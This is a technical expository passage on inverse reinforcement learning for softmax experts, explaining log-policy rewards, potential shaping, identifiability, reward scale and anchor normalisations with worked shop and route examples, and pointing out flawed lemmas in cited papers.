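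The estimator in effect reduces reward recovery to behaviour cloning, or learning to predict the expert's action from the state without modelling the action's consequences. An analyst can train any classifier that outputs action probabilities and use their logarithms as the reward estimates.

The log-policy reward also solves the full problem exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) considers the likelihood of the expert's actions when the reward and the expected future value must satisfy the soft Bellman equation, without normalising the reward. A reward of log π(a|s) and an expected future value of zero satisfy the equation and maximise the likelihood. An agent planning ahead with this reward would therefore reproduce the expert's choices exactly, whatever its discount factor.

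*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* starts the same way but allows temperatures other than 1. It estimates the policy by maximum likelihood, usually with a penalty for complexity, and multiplies the log-probabilities by the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the example's rewards become −1.39, −2.41 and −3.22. A least-squares step then uses the scaled log-probabilities to select a reward function.

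The log-policy reward is strange if read as a literal description of the expert's tastes. No action has a positive reward. In every state, the average reward of the expert's choices cancels their entropy. In the 50/30/20 example, these are −1.03 and 1.03. The expert's prospects are therefore equally good everywhere, so a driver in a traffic jam is no worse off than one on an open road. The first version of van der Laan and colleagues' paper treats a zero value of log Σ_a exp r(s,a) as one possible reward normalisation. This normalisation selects a single reward from those that fit, but hardly anyone would defend it as a fact about preferences. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore call log π a pseudo-reward and convert it to a more meaningful normalisation when they want the reward itself.

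### Test functions that depend only on the state

Suppose an analyst drops the constraint and asks only that the exponentiated rewards match every moment:

E[h(S,A)] = E[Σ_a exp r(S,a) h(S,a)]

Let h equal 1 for every action in one state s and 0 elsewhere. The condition becomes ρ(s) = ρ(s) Σ_a exp r(s,a), so the exponentiated rewards in that state must sum to one. The moment conditions already impose this constraint through the test functions that depend only on the state.

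Now suppose the analyst divides by the sum and uses an explicit softmax, exp r(s,a) / Σ_b exp r(s,b). These probabilities sum to one for any reward, so the same test function gives ρ(s) = ρ(s), which doesn't constrain the reward.

In the 50/30/20 example, the unnormalised version has three equations, exp r_A = 0.5, exp r_B = 0.3 and exp r_C = 0.2, which have exactly one solution for the three unknown rewards. In the softmax version, the three fitted probabilities always sum to one, so once two of them match the expert's, the third does too. That leaves two independent equations for three unknowns, and both (0.92, 0.41, 0) and (−0.69, −1.20, −1.61) satisfy them. The extra equation in the unnormalised version contains no information about the expert, because every expert's action probabilities sum to one.

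This affects how an analyst should read a check on the fitted model, such as a comparison of how often the expert and the model are inside the shop. The two frequencies agree automatically if the check evaluates a softmax policy at the states in the expert's record. When the model's own actions determine which states it visits, the frequencies can differ, as they did when purchases were the only feature.

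The moment conditions also lead to an objective that needs no constraint. Substituting ρ(s) for the multiplier in the Lagrangian and dropping a constant leaves

E[r(S,A)] − E[Σ_a exp r(S,a)]

The second term penalises large rewards, so adding 10 to all of them no longer raises the score. In the example, the log-policy reward scores −1.03 − 1 = −2.03. Adding 1 to every reward lowers the score to −2.75, and subtracting 1 lowers it to −2.40.

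Barthelmé and Chopin (2014), in *The Poisson transform for unnormalised statistical models*, study this objective for general models that specify probabilities only up to a constant. The name comes from treating the number of times each outcome occurs as an independent Poisson count. They write the score as f(s,a) + ν(s), with a free intercept ν for each conditioning state. With f held fixed, the derivative of the objective with respect to ν(s) is proportional to

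1 − Σ_a exp(f(s,a) + ν(s))

The best intercept is therefore the one that makes the exponentials sum to one. Barthelmé and Chopin prove that the method gives the same estimates and confidence intervals as ordinary maximum likelihood. They apply it to eye movements, where the next point of gaze depends on the current one, so each current point needs its own intercept. Some earlier work left these intercepts out to save computing time, but Barthelmé and Chopin warn that the resulting estimates do not, in general, converge to the right values as data accumulate.

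### Why a linear reward needs a term for each state

So far the reward could be any function. If it must be a weighted sum of features, there may be no useful reward that satisfies the constraint.

In the route example, A, B and C save 2, 1 and 0 minutes, and the reward is θ times the minutes saved. C's reward is always zero, so its exponential is 1, and the other two exponentials are positive, so the sum is greater than one for every weight θ. Adding a suitable constant b to all three rewards makes the sum equal one. At the weight of 0.466 that matches an average saving of 1.3 minutes, the exponentials sum to 5.13, so b is −log 5.13, or −1.64. The rewards are then −0.70, −1.17 and −1.64, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities 0.495, 0.310 and 0.195.

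One constant is not enough if the states differ. Suppose route A floods when it rains, so that on wet days the three routes save 0, 1 and 0 minutes. If x = exp θ, the exponentiated rewards, before b is added, sum to x² + x + 1 on dry days and x + 2 on wet days. A single constant can bring both sums to one only if they are equal, which requires x = 1, so θ = 0. All three rewards must then be −1.10, and the fitted policy takes each route a third of the time, however strongly the expert prefers to save time. With separate constants for dry and wet days, θ can take any value.

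Using a single constant lowers the log-likelihood more when the expert is more decisive. Suppose half the days are wet. If the expert follows the softmax rule with a weight of 0.466, the average log-likelihood falls by only 0.05 per choice, because this expert's choices are fairly even. With a weight of 3, the expert nearly always takes the fastest route, and the average falls by 0.81 per choice.

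Andreas, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015) study the same difficulty in language processing in *On the accuracy of self-normalized log-linear models*. A language model with a large vocabulary has to sum over every word to turn its scores into probabilities. Machine translation engineers avoided that sum by penalising the squared logarithm of the total during training, so that the raw scores were close to log-probabilities. This penalty is a soft version of the constraint that probabilities sum to one. It worked well in practice, and Andreas and colleagues wanted to know when it should be expected to work.

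In their example with three inputs and two outputs, as with the wet and dry days, the total is the same at all three inputs only when the two outputs are equally likely. They also show that the loss from imposing the constraint exactly is at most the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unconstrained model's predictions and equal probabilities. The loss in the route example reaches this limit at both weights. Allowing some departure from the constraint lowers the bound. Their results suggest that the hardest cases mix confident predictions for some inputs with nearly even ones for others. An expert who is decisive at some junctions and indifferent at others would be such a case.

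For the constrained estimator, van der Laan and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the reward class to contain every bounded function of the state alone. A later version of their paper uses this assumption to prove the moment-matching condition without a multiplier. Take any test function h in the class and change the reward from r to r + th, where t is a small number. The exponentials may no longer sum to one, but subtracting

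log Σ_a exp(r(s,a) + t h(s,a))

restores the sum. This correction depends only on the state, so the new reward is still in the class. The change is therefore permitted in both directions, and at the maximum its first-order effect must be zero, which gives the condition for h.

Without the state terms, the corrected reward may fall outside the class and the moments may not match. For example, with a single constant for wet and dry days, the expert with a weight of 0.466 saves 0.87 minutes on average, while the fitted policy saves 0.67.

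Even with a term for every state, the proof covers only test functions in the class. If the class contains minutes saved and functions of the state, the fitted policy matches the average minutes saved, and the remaining conditions require only that probabilities sum to one. So even with the constraint, the reward fitted to the 60/10/30 expert still ranks B above C.

Limiting the features causes a further problem when choices have later consequences, because the constrained estimator has no planning step to add the value of what comes next. The features must therefore account for the whole log-probability of an action, including the effect of those consequences.

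If a purchase is again the only feature in the shop example and each state has its own constant, the fitted policy enters the shop 50% of the time, because neither action outside is a purchase. The rate is 69% under maximum causal entropy and 80% for the expert. The constrained estimator can match the expert's 80% if the analyst adds a feature for entering. Its weight would be 1.39, which combines any immediate reward for entering with the value of the choice inside.

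## Which rewards reproduce the same action frequencies?

That weight of 1.39 is only one explanation of an expert who goes in 80% of the time and then buys half the time. Suppose again that γ is 0.9, and that the process ends with no further reward when the expert stays out, buys or leaves without buying. Each row of this table is a different reward, and all three produce exactly the same choices:

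| Reward | Stay out | Go in | Buy | Leave | Soft value outside | Soft value inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasant entry | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Costly entry | 0.39 | −2.72 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 2 | 5 |

In the second row, the expert gets a positive reward for going in and no reward for either action inside. In the third, the reward for going in is negative, and the expert goes in for the large rewards that follow.

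### Shaping leaves the choices unchanged

The three rewards differ by potential shaping. The analyst picks any number c(s) for each state, its potential, and replaces r(s,a) with

r(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s')]

Each action's new reward is its old reward plus the potential of the current state, minus the discounted potential expected in the next state. A potential of 2 outside and 5 inside turns the first row of the table into the third. Going in gains 2 and loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its reward falls from −0.22 to −2.72. Buying gains 5 and loses nothing, because the potential is zero once the process has ended.

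To prove that the softmax policy stays the same, guess that the new soft Q is Q(s,a) + c(s). The new soft value is then

log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a) + c(s)) = V(s) + c(s)

and the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

r(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s')] + γ E[V(s') + c(s')] = Q(s,a) + c(s)

The guess therefore satisfies the equation. As Kang notes in this proof, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the guess is correct for any bounded potential. In the softmax formula, exp c(s) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

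### No other change does

The converse is just as short. Suppose that two rewards, r₁ and r₂, give the same policy under the same next-state probabilities, discount factor and temperature. With the temperature at 1, log π(a|s) equals both Q₁(s,a) − V₁(s) and Q₂(s,a) − V₂(s). So Q₁ − Q₂ equals V₁ − V₂, which depends only on the state. Call this difference c(s). Subtracting one soft Bellman equation from the other gives

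r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − Q₂(s,a) − γ E[V₁(s') − V₂(s')] = c(s) − γ E[c(s')]

which is potential shaping. Every reward that matches the expert therefore has the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

for some function v of the state. The log-policy reward has a soft value of zero everywhere, so shaping it by v produces a reward whose soft value is v.

Economists had this result first. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) followed Hotz and Miller in treating the Bellman equations as moment conditions, and worked out exactly how much the choices leave undetermined. Kang credits them with proving that two utilities with the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the counterpart for experts who maximise reward plus entropy. For any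 policy that gives every action positive probability, and any choice of soft values, they construct the only reward that produces both.

With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy determines only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining ambiguity is n unknowns, one soft value per state. In the shop, there are four rewards and two independent frequencies, which leaves two unknowns, the soft values outside and inside.

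The converse depends on the softmax rule. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes which policy is best, so it doesn't affect an expert who always takes the best action. But many other reward changes don't affect such an expert either. If A is the best of three one-off choices, the expert already takes it every time, and raising its reward from 1 to 5 changes nothing. A softmax expert would take A more often, so their frequencies rule this change out.

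The theorem also covers only states that the expert can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to problems with continuous states and actions and a fixed horizon, where the matching rewards can also differ in any way in places the expert never reaches. A softmax expert gives every action some probability, so the starting point and the environment determine which states are unreachable, and these are the same for every softmax expert in that environment.

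### What more data and more test functions can do

The fitted policy determines the model's average for every test function. Two rewards that differ by shaping have the same policy, so each test function has the same average under both rewards, whether the average is taken over the expert's states or the model's own trajectories. Each sequence of states and actions also has the same probability under both rewards, so even test functions of whole histories have the same averages.

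Adding test functions still helps until the fitted policy reproduces all of the expert's frequencies. In the route example, a feature for B was enough to correct the ranking for the expert who chose 60/10/30. Once all the frequencies match, the remaining rewards differ only by shaping, and more test functions or more choices by the same expert will not narrow them down. The unnormalised moment conditions returned a single reward only because they set every soft value to zero.

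In a simulation from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, several methods started from the same estimated policy, so they all had the same average loss on held-out choices, 1.608. That loss could not show which method's reward was most accurate, even though the rewards' mean squared errors ranged from 0.63 to 3.40. The log-policy reward had the largest error. The most accurate method used the fact that one action's true reward was zero, which could not have been inferred from the choices.

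A different expert with the same reward can provide new information. For example, someone with a discount factor of 0.5 would enter the shop 80% of the time under the first reward in the table, 75% under the second and 35% under the third. If they enter 75% of the time, the only rewards that fit are the second and versions of it that add the same constant to both actions outside. That constant doesn't affect anyone's choices, because nobody comes back outside to choose again.

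Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two experts with the same reward generally identify it up to a constant, provided the experts' discount factors or next-state probabilities differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states how much they must differ as a rank condition. Requiring both policies to be consistent with one reward gives a linear system in 2n unknown soft values, n for each expert. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither expert's choices, so the system's rank is at most 2n − 1. The reward is identified up to that constant exactly when the rank equals 2n − 1.

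A known deadline can have a similar effect, even with one expert. At the last step, the only future value is a known final payoff, so the log-odds give the differences between rewards directly. If the reward is the same at every step, the analyst can subtract those differences from the log-odds one step earlier. The remainder shows how much more the expert values reaching one state than another. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kuno Kim and colleagues, prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant when the expert can reach every state in time and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied states. If the reward can change from step to step, it is no longer identified in this way.

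### When the weights of a linear reward are unique

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features, θ·f(s,a), rules out most shaping, because the shaped reward is usually no longer such a sum. Two sets of weights, θ and θ + ξ, give the same policy exactly when

ξ·f(s,a) = c(s) − γ E[c(s')]

for some potential c. The weights are therefore unique if no combination of the features, other than the one with all weights zero, is itself a shaping term.

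Suppose that the analyst describes the shop with two features, one for going in and one for taking either action inside. A potential of 1 inside and 0 outside gives −0.9 for going in and +1 for each action inside, which is a combination of these two features. An entry fee of 0.9 cancels a pleasure of 1 that comes one step later, so no record of choices can tell whether the expert pays the fee and enjoys the visit or does neither. All weights on the line

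(weight on going in) + 0.9 × (weight on being inside) = 0.76

reproduce the 80% and have the same likelihood.

The algorithm from the maximum-entropy derivation still returns one answer. Its gradient is always a multiple of (1, 0.9), so it moves straight towards the line and stops there. Starting from zero, it returns weights of 0.42 and 0.38. Starting from −1 and 1, it returns −0.52 and 1.43. Both runs end with a gradient of zero and a perfect match, so whether the expert appears to like or dislike going in depends on where the analyst started.

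The second derivative of the likelihood reveals the problem. Let F(s,a) again be the discounted feature total that the model expects after action a in state s. As the weights move in direction ξ, the discounted log-likelihood with unlimited data curves downwards at the rate

E[Σ_t γ^t Var(ξ·F(s_t,a))]

where the states come from the fitted policy and the variance is over its actions in each state. For the direction (−0.9, 1), staying out and going in both have a total of zero, while both actions inside have a total of 1. The variance is zero in each state, so the likelihood is flat. In the original route example, the curvature is the variance of minutes saved, which is 0.60 at the fitted weight, so that weight is unique.

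Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive this curvature for undiscounted problems with a fixed end time. They prove that the flat directions are exactly those that shaping produces along the paths the expert can take, and that these directions do not depend on the weights. An analyst can therefore look for them with all weights set to zero, before fitting anything.

With finitely many reachable states, the condition can also be checked from the rank of a matrix. The matrix has a row for each state–action pair, a column for each of the d features, and a column for each of the n reachable states. Each state's column contains the shaping terms produced by a potential of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The weights are unique exactly when the matrix has rank d + n. The shop has four state–action pairs, two features and two states, so unique weights require rank 4, but the matrix has rank 3. Replacing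 the feature for being inside with one for buying raises the rank to 4 and makes both weights unique.

The matrix has nk rows, so at most n(k − 1) features can have unique weights. Giving each action in each state its own feature reproduces any expert's frequencies, but it exceeds this limit and makes every shaping direction flat. Adding features improves the match but can make the weights less certain.

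Even when the weights are unique, the recovered reward can be wrong. Uniqueness means that the chosen features can express only one shaped version of the reward, and the expert's actual reward may be a different version.

### Reward scale

The converse assumed a known temperature. With temperature τ, dividing both equations for the soft values by τ gives

Q/τ = r/τ + γ E[V(s')/τ] and V/τ = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

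The reward appears only as r/τ, so choices alone cannot separate its scale from the temperature. If the temperature is known, the rewards that reproduce the action frequencies are τ log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ E[c(s')], as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* also proves. If the temperature is unknown, the same formula works with any positive τ, so the size of the reward is not meaningful on its own.

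An expert who chooses more decisively than another does not necessarily care more. Suppose one expert takes actions A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, while a second takes A 66% of the time, B 24% and C the rest. The second expert could have rewards twice as large at the same temperature, or the same rewards at half the temperature.

Changing the scale of the weights preserves orderings and ratios. If the fitted weights are unique, with 0.466 per minute saved and −0.20 per dollar spent, then saving a minute is worth $2.33 to the expert at any temperature. The analyst needs outside information, such as the true weight on a dollar, to say how much the expert cares about either time or money.

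### What the choices do identify

The log-odds between two actions equal the difference between their soft Q-values divided by the temperature, so the analyst can recover this scaled difference without knowing the next-state probabilities or the discount factor.

With the next-state probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature known, differences in value between policies are identified as well. Take any policy and follow it from state s₀. Shaping adds the following to its discounted rewards:

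E[Σ_t γ^t (c(s_t) − γ c(s_{t+1}))]

The potential subtracted at each step is added back at the next, so the discounted shaping terms over the first t steps sum to c(s₀) − γ^t c(s_t). The second term vanishes as t grows because the potential is bounded. Shaping therefore adds c(s₀) to the value of every policy, which leaves the difference in value between any two policies that start in the same state unchanged.

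In the shop example, always going in and buying is worth 0.76 more than always staying out under all three rewards. The two values are −0.85 and −1.61 under the log-policy reward, 0.76 and 0 under the pleasant-entry reward, and 1.15 and 0.39 under the costly-entry reward. Adding each policy's entropy to its value would keep the gap the same across rewards, since the entropy does not depend on the reward.

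The three rewards give the same gap between the two policies only if the environment stays the same. If the analyst evaluates the policies at a discount factor of 0.5, the gap becomes 1.04 under the first reward, stays at 0.76 under the second and becomes −0.96 under the third, which reverses the ranking. Both policies must also start in the same state. The soft values in the table are 1.61 outside and 0.69 inside under the second reward, but 2 and 5 under the third, so the analyst cannot tell from the choices whether the expert would rather be outside or inside.

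### Why a good fit does not make the expert a reward maximiser

Maximum likelihood chooses the reward under which the expert's behaviour is most probable. Some other behaviour would generally earn more of this reward than the expert's does.

The 50/30/20 expert does not maximise the log-policy reward, even though this reward reproduces their action frequencies exactly and no other reward has a higher likelihood. The expert averages −1.03 per choice under it, 0.34 less than the −0.69 earned by always taking A. The shortfall is the same under any other matching reward, such as 0.92, 0.41 and 0, because the action frequencies determine the differences in value between actions. An expert with a positive temperature maximises a matching reward only if every policy earns the same amount of it.

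The expert maximises reward plus entropy. Under the log-policy reward, this sum is 0 for the 50/30/20 policy and −0.69 for always taking A. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in general, a policy's shortfall in reward plus entropy equals the temperature times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its trajectories from those of the softmax policy. A perfect fit makes this divergence zero, so the expert's reward plus entropy is as high as possible, but its reward alone may not be.

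*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025), which presents a method for learning rewards from a fixed dataset, assumes that the expert follows a softmax policy that gives every action positive probability. But it mistakenly infers in Lemma 2 that the expert's action has the highest Q-value in every state the expert visits, and concludes in Theorem 2 that the expert has the highest expected discounted return of any policy.

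The error is in the proof of the lemma. Park differentiates the log-probability of one observed action and sets the result to zero, which would require that action to have a probability of 1. The likelihood averages over all the actions the expert takes. Its derivative with respect to Q(s,b) is proportional to

π_E(b|s) − π_θ(b|s)

where π_E is the expert policy and π_θ the fitted one. Setting this to zero makes the two policies equal, so the fitted policy is just as random as the expert. In the 50/30/20 example, the lemma would require A, B and C all to have the highest Q, because the expert takes all three. Equal Qs would make the softmax policy choose each a third of the time.

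Theorem 2 relies on Lemma 2, so its proof fails too. If "return" included the entropy bonus, the theorem's conclusion could hold for a perfect fit, but the lemma would still be false. The abstract claims only that the expert is soft-optimal under the learned reward, meaning optimal when the return includes the entropy bonus. Park's experiments do not depend on the theorem, because Park trains new policies on the learned rewards and measures their performance in simulated robotics tasks.

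## How does fixing one action's reward select a single answer?

Even unlimited data from one expert does not determine the soft value, which is one unknown number per state. Selecting a single reward therefore requires one more equation per state. We get this equation by fixing the reward of an anchor action a₀ at a known number g(s) in each state s. The expert's action probabilities, the next-state probabilities and the discount factor then determine every other reward.

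Kang proves this in three steps and credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar. The first step uses the fact that log-odds equal differences in soft Q, so only the anchor action's soft Q remains to be found.

The second is an equation for the soft value. The softmax rule gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s), and the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s,a₀) = g(s) + γ E[V(s')|s,a₀]. Setting the two equal gives

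V(s) = g(s) − log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s')|s,a₀]

This equation is linear in V because the observed probability of the anchor replaces the log of a sum of exponentials. It has the same form as the equation for the value of always taking the anchor and collecting g(s) − log π(a₀|s) each time, and it has one bounded solution because γ is below one. If the expert rarely takes the anchor, another action in that state must be much better, so the soft value is high.

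The soft Bellman equation then gives the rewards:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')|s,a]

In the shop example, suppose staying out and leaving without buying both have zero reward. Both actions end the process, so the soft value is −log 0.2 = 1.61 outside and −log 0.5 = 0.69 inside. The reward for going in is −0.22 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.76, which is the pleasant-entry reward from before.

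The proof works for any known anchor reward, but the expert's choices can't show whether the analyst has the right one. Econirl's *Identification and Anchors* warns that a wrong anchor reward still gives a reward that fits the expert's policy perfectly. Suppose that leaving the shop really has a reward of 1. Then buying also has a reward of 1, and the reward for going in is −0.14, not 0.76, so a mistake about one state has changed the sign of a reward in another.

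*Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* (2026) notes that the other rewards are affine functions of the anchor's rewards, so the size of such a mistake is easy to work out. An analyst who knows only that leaving is worth between 0 and 1 can still conclude that going in is worth between −0.14 and 0.76.

### A prize for leaving or a cost of staying

The choice of anchor can matter even more when an action keeps the expert in the same state. Suppose an expert in state X stays there with probability 0.25 and moves to state Y with probability 0.75. The expert never leaves Y, where it chooses between two actions equally often. The discount factor is again 0.9.

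Suppose staying in X and one of the actions in Y both have a reward of zero. The soft value of Y then satisfies V(Y) = 0.69 + 0.9 V(Y), so V(Y) is 6.93, and the other action in Y must have a reward of zero too. Similarly, V(X) = 1.39 + 0.9 V(X), so V(X) is 13.86. The soft Q of staying is 0.9 × 13.86 = 12.48. Moving is three times as likely as staying, so its soft Q is higher by log 3 = 1.10, at 13.58. Of that, 0.9 × 6.93 = 6.24 comes from the value of Y, so the immediate reward for moving is the remaining 7.34.

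Now let moving have a reward of zero instead, along with the other action in Y. The soft value of Y is still 6.93, but that of X falls to 6.53, and the reward for staying is −0.73.

Both rewards reproduce the expert's choices perfectly. Under one, the expert receives 7.34 on leaving X, and under the other, it loses 0.73 for every step spent there. Losing 0.73 at every step forever adds up to a discounted loss of 7.34, ten times as much, so the total reward from any plan differs by exactly 7.34 between the two, no matter when the expert leaves. Both rewards therefore give the expert the same incentive to leave sooner.

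The prize has to be large because an expert who stays can still collect it at the next step, discounted by only a tenth.

Economists meet this problem when they study firms entering and leaving markets. A firm may close because closing pays well, perhaps through the sale of its equipment, or because staying open is expensive. Economists cannot determine all three of entry costs, fixed operating costs and exit values from the firm's choices, and *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that applied studies set one of the three to zero.

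### Fixing an average reward

Some problems have no obvious anchor, and in others the expert almost never takes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, a companion to van der Laan and colleagues' paper on inference, therefore generalises the idea. The analyst chooses a reference policy μ(a|s) and fixes the average reward under it:

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

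An anchor is the special case in which μ always takes a₀, which can differ between states. If μ gives every action equal probability and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

The solution uses an ordinary value function, with no entropy bonus. Let Q_μ(s,a) be the expected discounted total of log π − g for someone who takes action a in state s and follows μ from then on. It is the only bounded solution of

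Q_μ(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ_b μ(b|s') Q_μ(s',b)]

and the reward is

r(s,a) = g(s) + Q_μ(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q_μ(s,b)

Averaging this reward over μ cancels the two Q_μ terms and leaves g(s), as required. The reward also fits the expert. If we define V(s) = −Σ_b μ(b|s) Q_μ(s,b), the equation for Q_μ turns the formula into r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')], the form every matching reward must have.

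With staying as the anchor in X, Q_μ is −13.863 for staying and −6.526 for moving. The difference is the prize of 7.337.

The paper calls the resulting method GenPQR, for generalised policy-to-Q-to-reward. An analyst who wants to try a different normalisation can keep the estimated policy and solve only the linear equation again. For the two-state expert, four choices give these results:

| Normalisation | Reward for staying | Reward for moving | Reward for each action in Y | Expert's average reward in X |
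|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is the anchor | 0 | 7.34 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Moving is the anchor | −0.73 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Rewards sum to zero | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Log-policy reward | −1.39 | −0.29 | −0.69 | −0.56 |

The log-policy reward is in the same family, with the expert policy as μ and g(s) equal to minus the entropy of the expert's choices in state s.

### What could justify each choice

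Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. But it can still affect what the analyst concludes.

Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a test for when this matters. A normalisation is harmless for a quantity only if that quantity has the same value in every equivalent version of the model. In the two-state example, always moving is worth 7.34 more than always staying under all four rewards, so the analyst can report that difference without justifying the choice of anchor. The gap in immediate reward between moving and staying ranges from 0.73 to 7.34 across the four rewards, so reporting it does require justifying the anchor. Predictions for an expert with a different discount factor can require this too.

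Percentages are especially risky because they depend on where zero is set. Gao points out that warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius but only 3.6% in Kelvin. Always staying in X is worth 0 under one anchor and −7.34 under the other, so a percentage improvement on it would be meaningless.

When actions affect future states, changing one state's anchor also changes the rewards of actions that lead to that state, by an amount that depends on how likely they are to lead there. For this reason, Gao says it is well known that setting the outside option's reward to zero in dynamic discrete choice is not a harmless normalization.

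The best justification for an anchor is a fact about the setting. In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) suggest "doing nothing" as the natural anchor, since a firm that doesn't sell a product or enter a market usually earns nothing from it. They apply the idea to airlines deciding which markets to enter. This choice of anchor is less convincing for a firm already in a market, because leaving may earn or cost the firm money.

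Farming provides an example of an anchor with no such fact behind it. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) considers farmers who plant either corn or soybeans each year, where the payoff from a crop depends on what grew there the year before. Setting the soybean payoff to zero does not simply turn the corn payoff into corn's advantage over soybeans. The recovered figure is

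(corn payoff − soybean payoff this year) − γ × (effect on next year's soybean payoff of planting soybeans now instead of corn)

Suppose soybeans earn 0.5 less after soybeans than after corn. With a discount factor of 0.9, the zero normalisation then overstates corn's current advantage by 0.45, because it counts part of the benefit of rotating crops as reward from corn itself.

Making rewards sum to zero treats all actions alike, which is convenient when no action stands out. It is harder to defend as a claim about the expert, because it means that the average reward across actions is the same in every state. For example, the treatments available to a patient in severe pain and those available to a patient about to go home would both have an average immediate reward of zero. The result also depends on how the analyst lists the actions, because recording one action as two gives it double weight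 in the average.

Outcome data can replace these assumptions with a measurement. Suppose a separate dataset records the state and realised outcome for people following the expert policy, and the outcome equals the reward on average. The analyst can then use the expert policy as μ and the average outcome in each state as g(s). This dataset doesn't need to record people's actions, because the choice data show how the reward varies between actions.

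If outcomes in the two-state example averaged 2 in X and 0 in Y, the reward would be −0.45 for staying and 2.82 for moving, so neither anchor would have been right. But the method assumes that the measured outcome is everything the expert cares about and is on the same scale as the reward. Recovery times, for example, would leave out a doctor's concern about the cost of treatment.

Long-run results can play the same role. If historical records show the value h(s) of following a reference policy μ, such as standard medical care, the analyst can set

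g(s) = h(s) − γ Σ_a μ(a|s) E[h(s')|s,a]

This subtracts the future part of the value and leaves the average immediate reward. In the two-state example, learning that staying in X forever is worth −7.34 would give g(X) = −7.34 + 0.9 × 7.34 = −0.73, the reward for staying one step.

### Why the log-odds are not enough

Analysts often want an average of the reward, such as the mean reward of one action or the coefficient on a feature. The first version of van der Laan and colleagues' paper, dated 1 January 2026, included a shortcut for such averages. According to its Lemma 2, any weighted average of the reward normalised to g = 0 equals the same average of the centred log policy, which is

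log π(a|s) − Σ_b μ(b|s) log π(b|s)

With an anchor, this is the log-odds of each action against the anchor. The paper concluded that economists using a zero-reward anchor could estimate the coefficients of a linear reward without dynamic programming.

The lemma is false when actions affect the future. In the two-state example with staying as the anchor, the lemma gives log 0.75 − log 0.25 = 1.10 for the weights that pick out moving in X, but the reward for moving is 7.34.

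Subtracting the anchor's reward equation from the equation for any other action shows what is missing. When the anchor's reward is zero,

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) + γ (E[V(s')|s,a₀] − E[V(s')|s,a])

The lemma leaves out the last term, which is the discounted difference between the expected value of the next state after the anchor action and after the other action. Here it is 0.9 × (13.86 − 6.93) = 6.24. The term is zero if γ is zero or if the two actions lead to equally valuable states on average. Theorem 2 in the first version gives the correct formula for the reward, so it contradicts the lemma.

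The gap remains even when every transition has positive density, as the paper assumes. The example breaks this assumption because an expert in Y can never return to X. Suppose instead that each action leads to the unintended state 1% of the time, and the expert's action probabilities stay the same. The reward for moving is then 6.28, but the lemma still gives 1.10. If the unintended state occurs 0.1% of the time, the reward is 7.21.

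The November 2026 version replaces the shortcut with a balance equation. Let w(s,a) be the weights in the average that the analyst wants. The equation defines new weights α(s,a) by requiring that

E[α(S,A) (h(S,A) − γ Σ_b μ(b|S') h(S',b))] = E[w(S,A) (h(S,A) − Σ_b μ(b|S) h(S,b))]

for every function h, where S' is the next state. Take g to be zero and let h be Q_μ. The bracket on the left then averages to log π, and the bracket on the right is the normalised reward. So the average of log π with weights α equals the average of the reward with weights w.

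In the two-state example, the balance equation puts a total weight of 1 on the log-probability of moving, −10 on that of staying, and 9 on that of the anchor action in Y. This gives

log 0.75 − 10 log 0.25 + 9 log 0.5 = −0.288 + 13.863 − 6.238 = 7.337

These weights come from comparing two plans. The first is to move once and then always take the anchor in Y, which gives a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 anchor actions. The second is to take the anchor from the start and stay in X, which gives a discounted total of 10.

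If γ is zero, the balance equation has a short solution:

α(s,a) = w(s,a) − (μ(a|s)/π(a|s)) Σ_b π(b|s) w(s,b)

In the example, this puts weights of 1 on moving and −1 on staying, which gives the lemma's answer of 1.10. The first version used the short form for every discount factor, including in the theorem behind its bias corrections and standard errors for normalised rewards. The new version gives the short form only for γ = 0.

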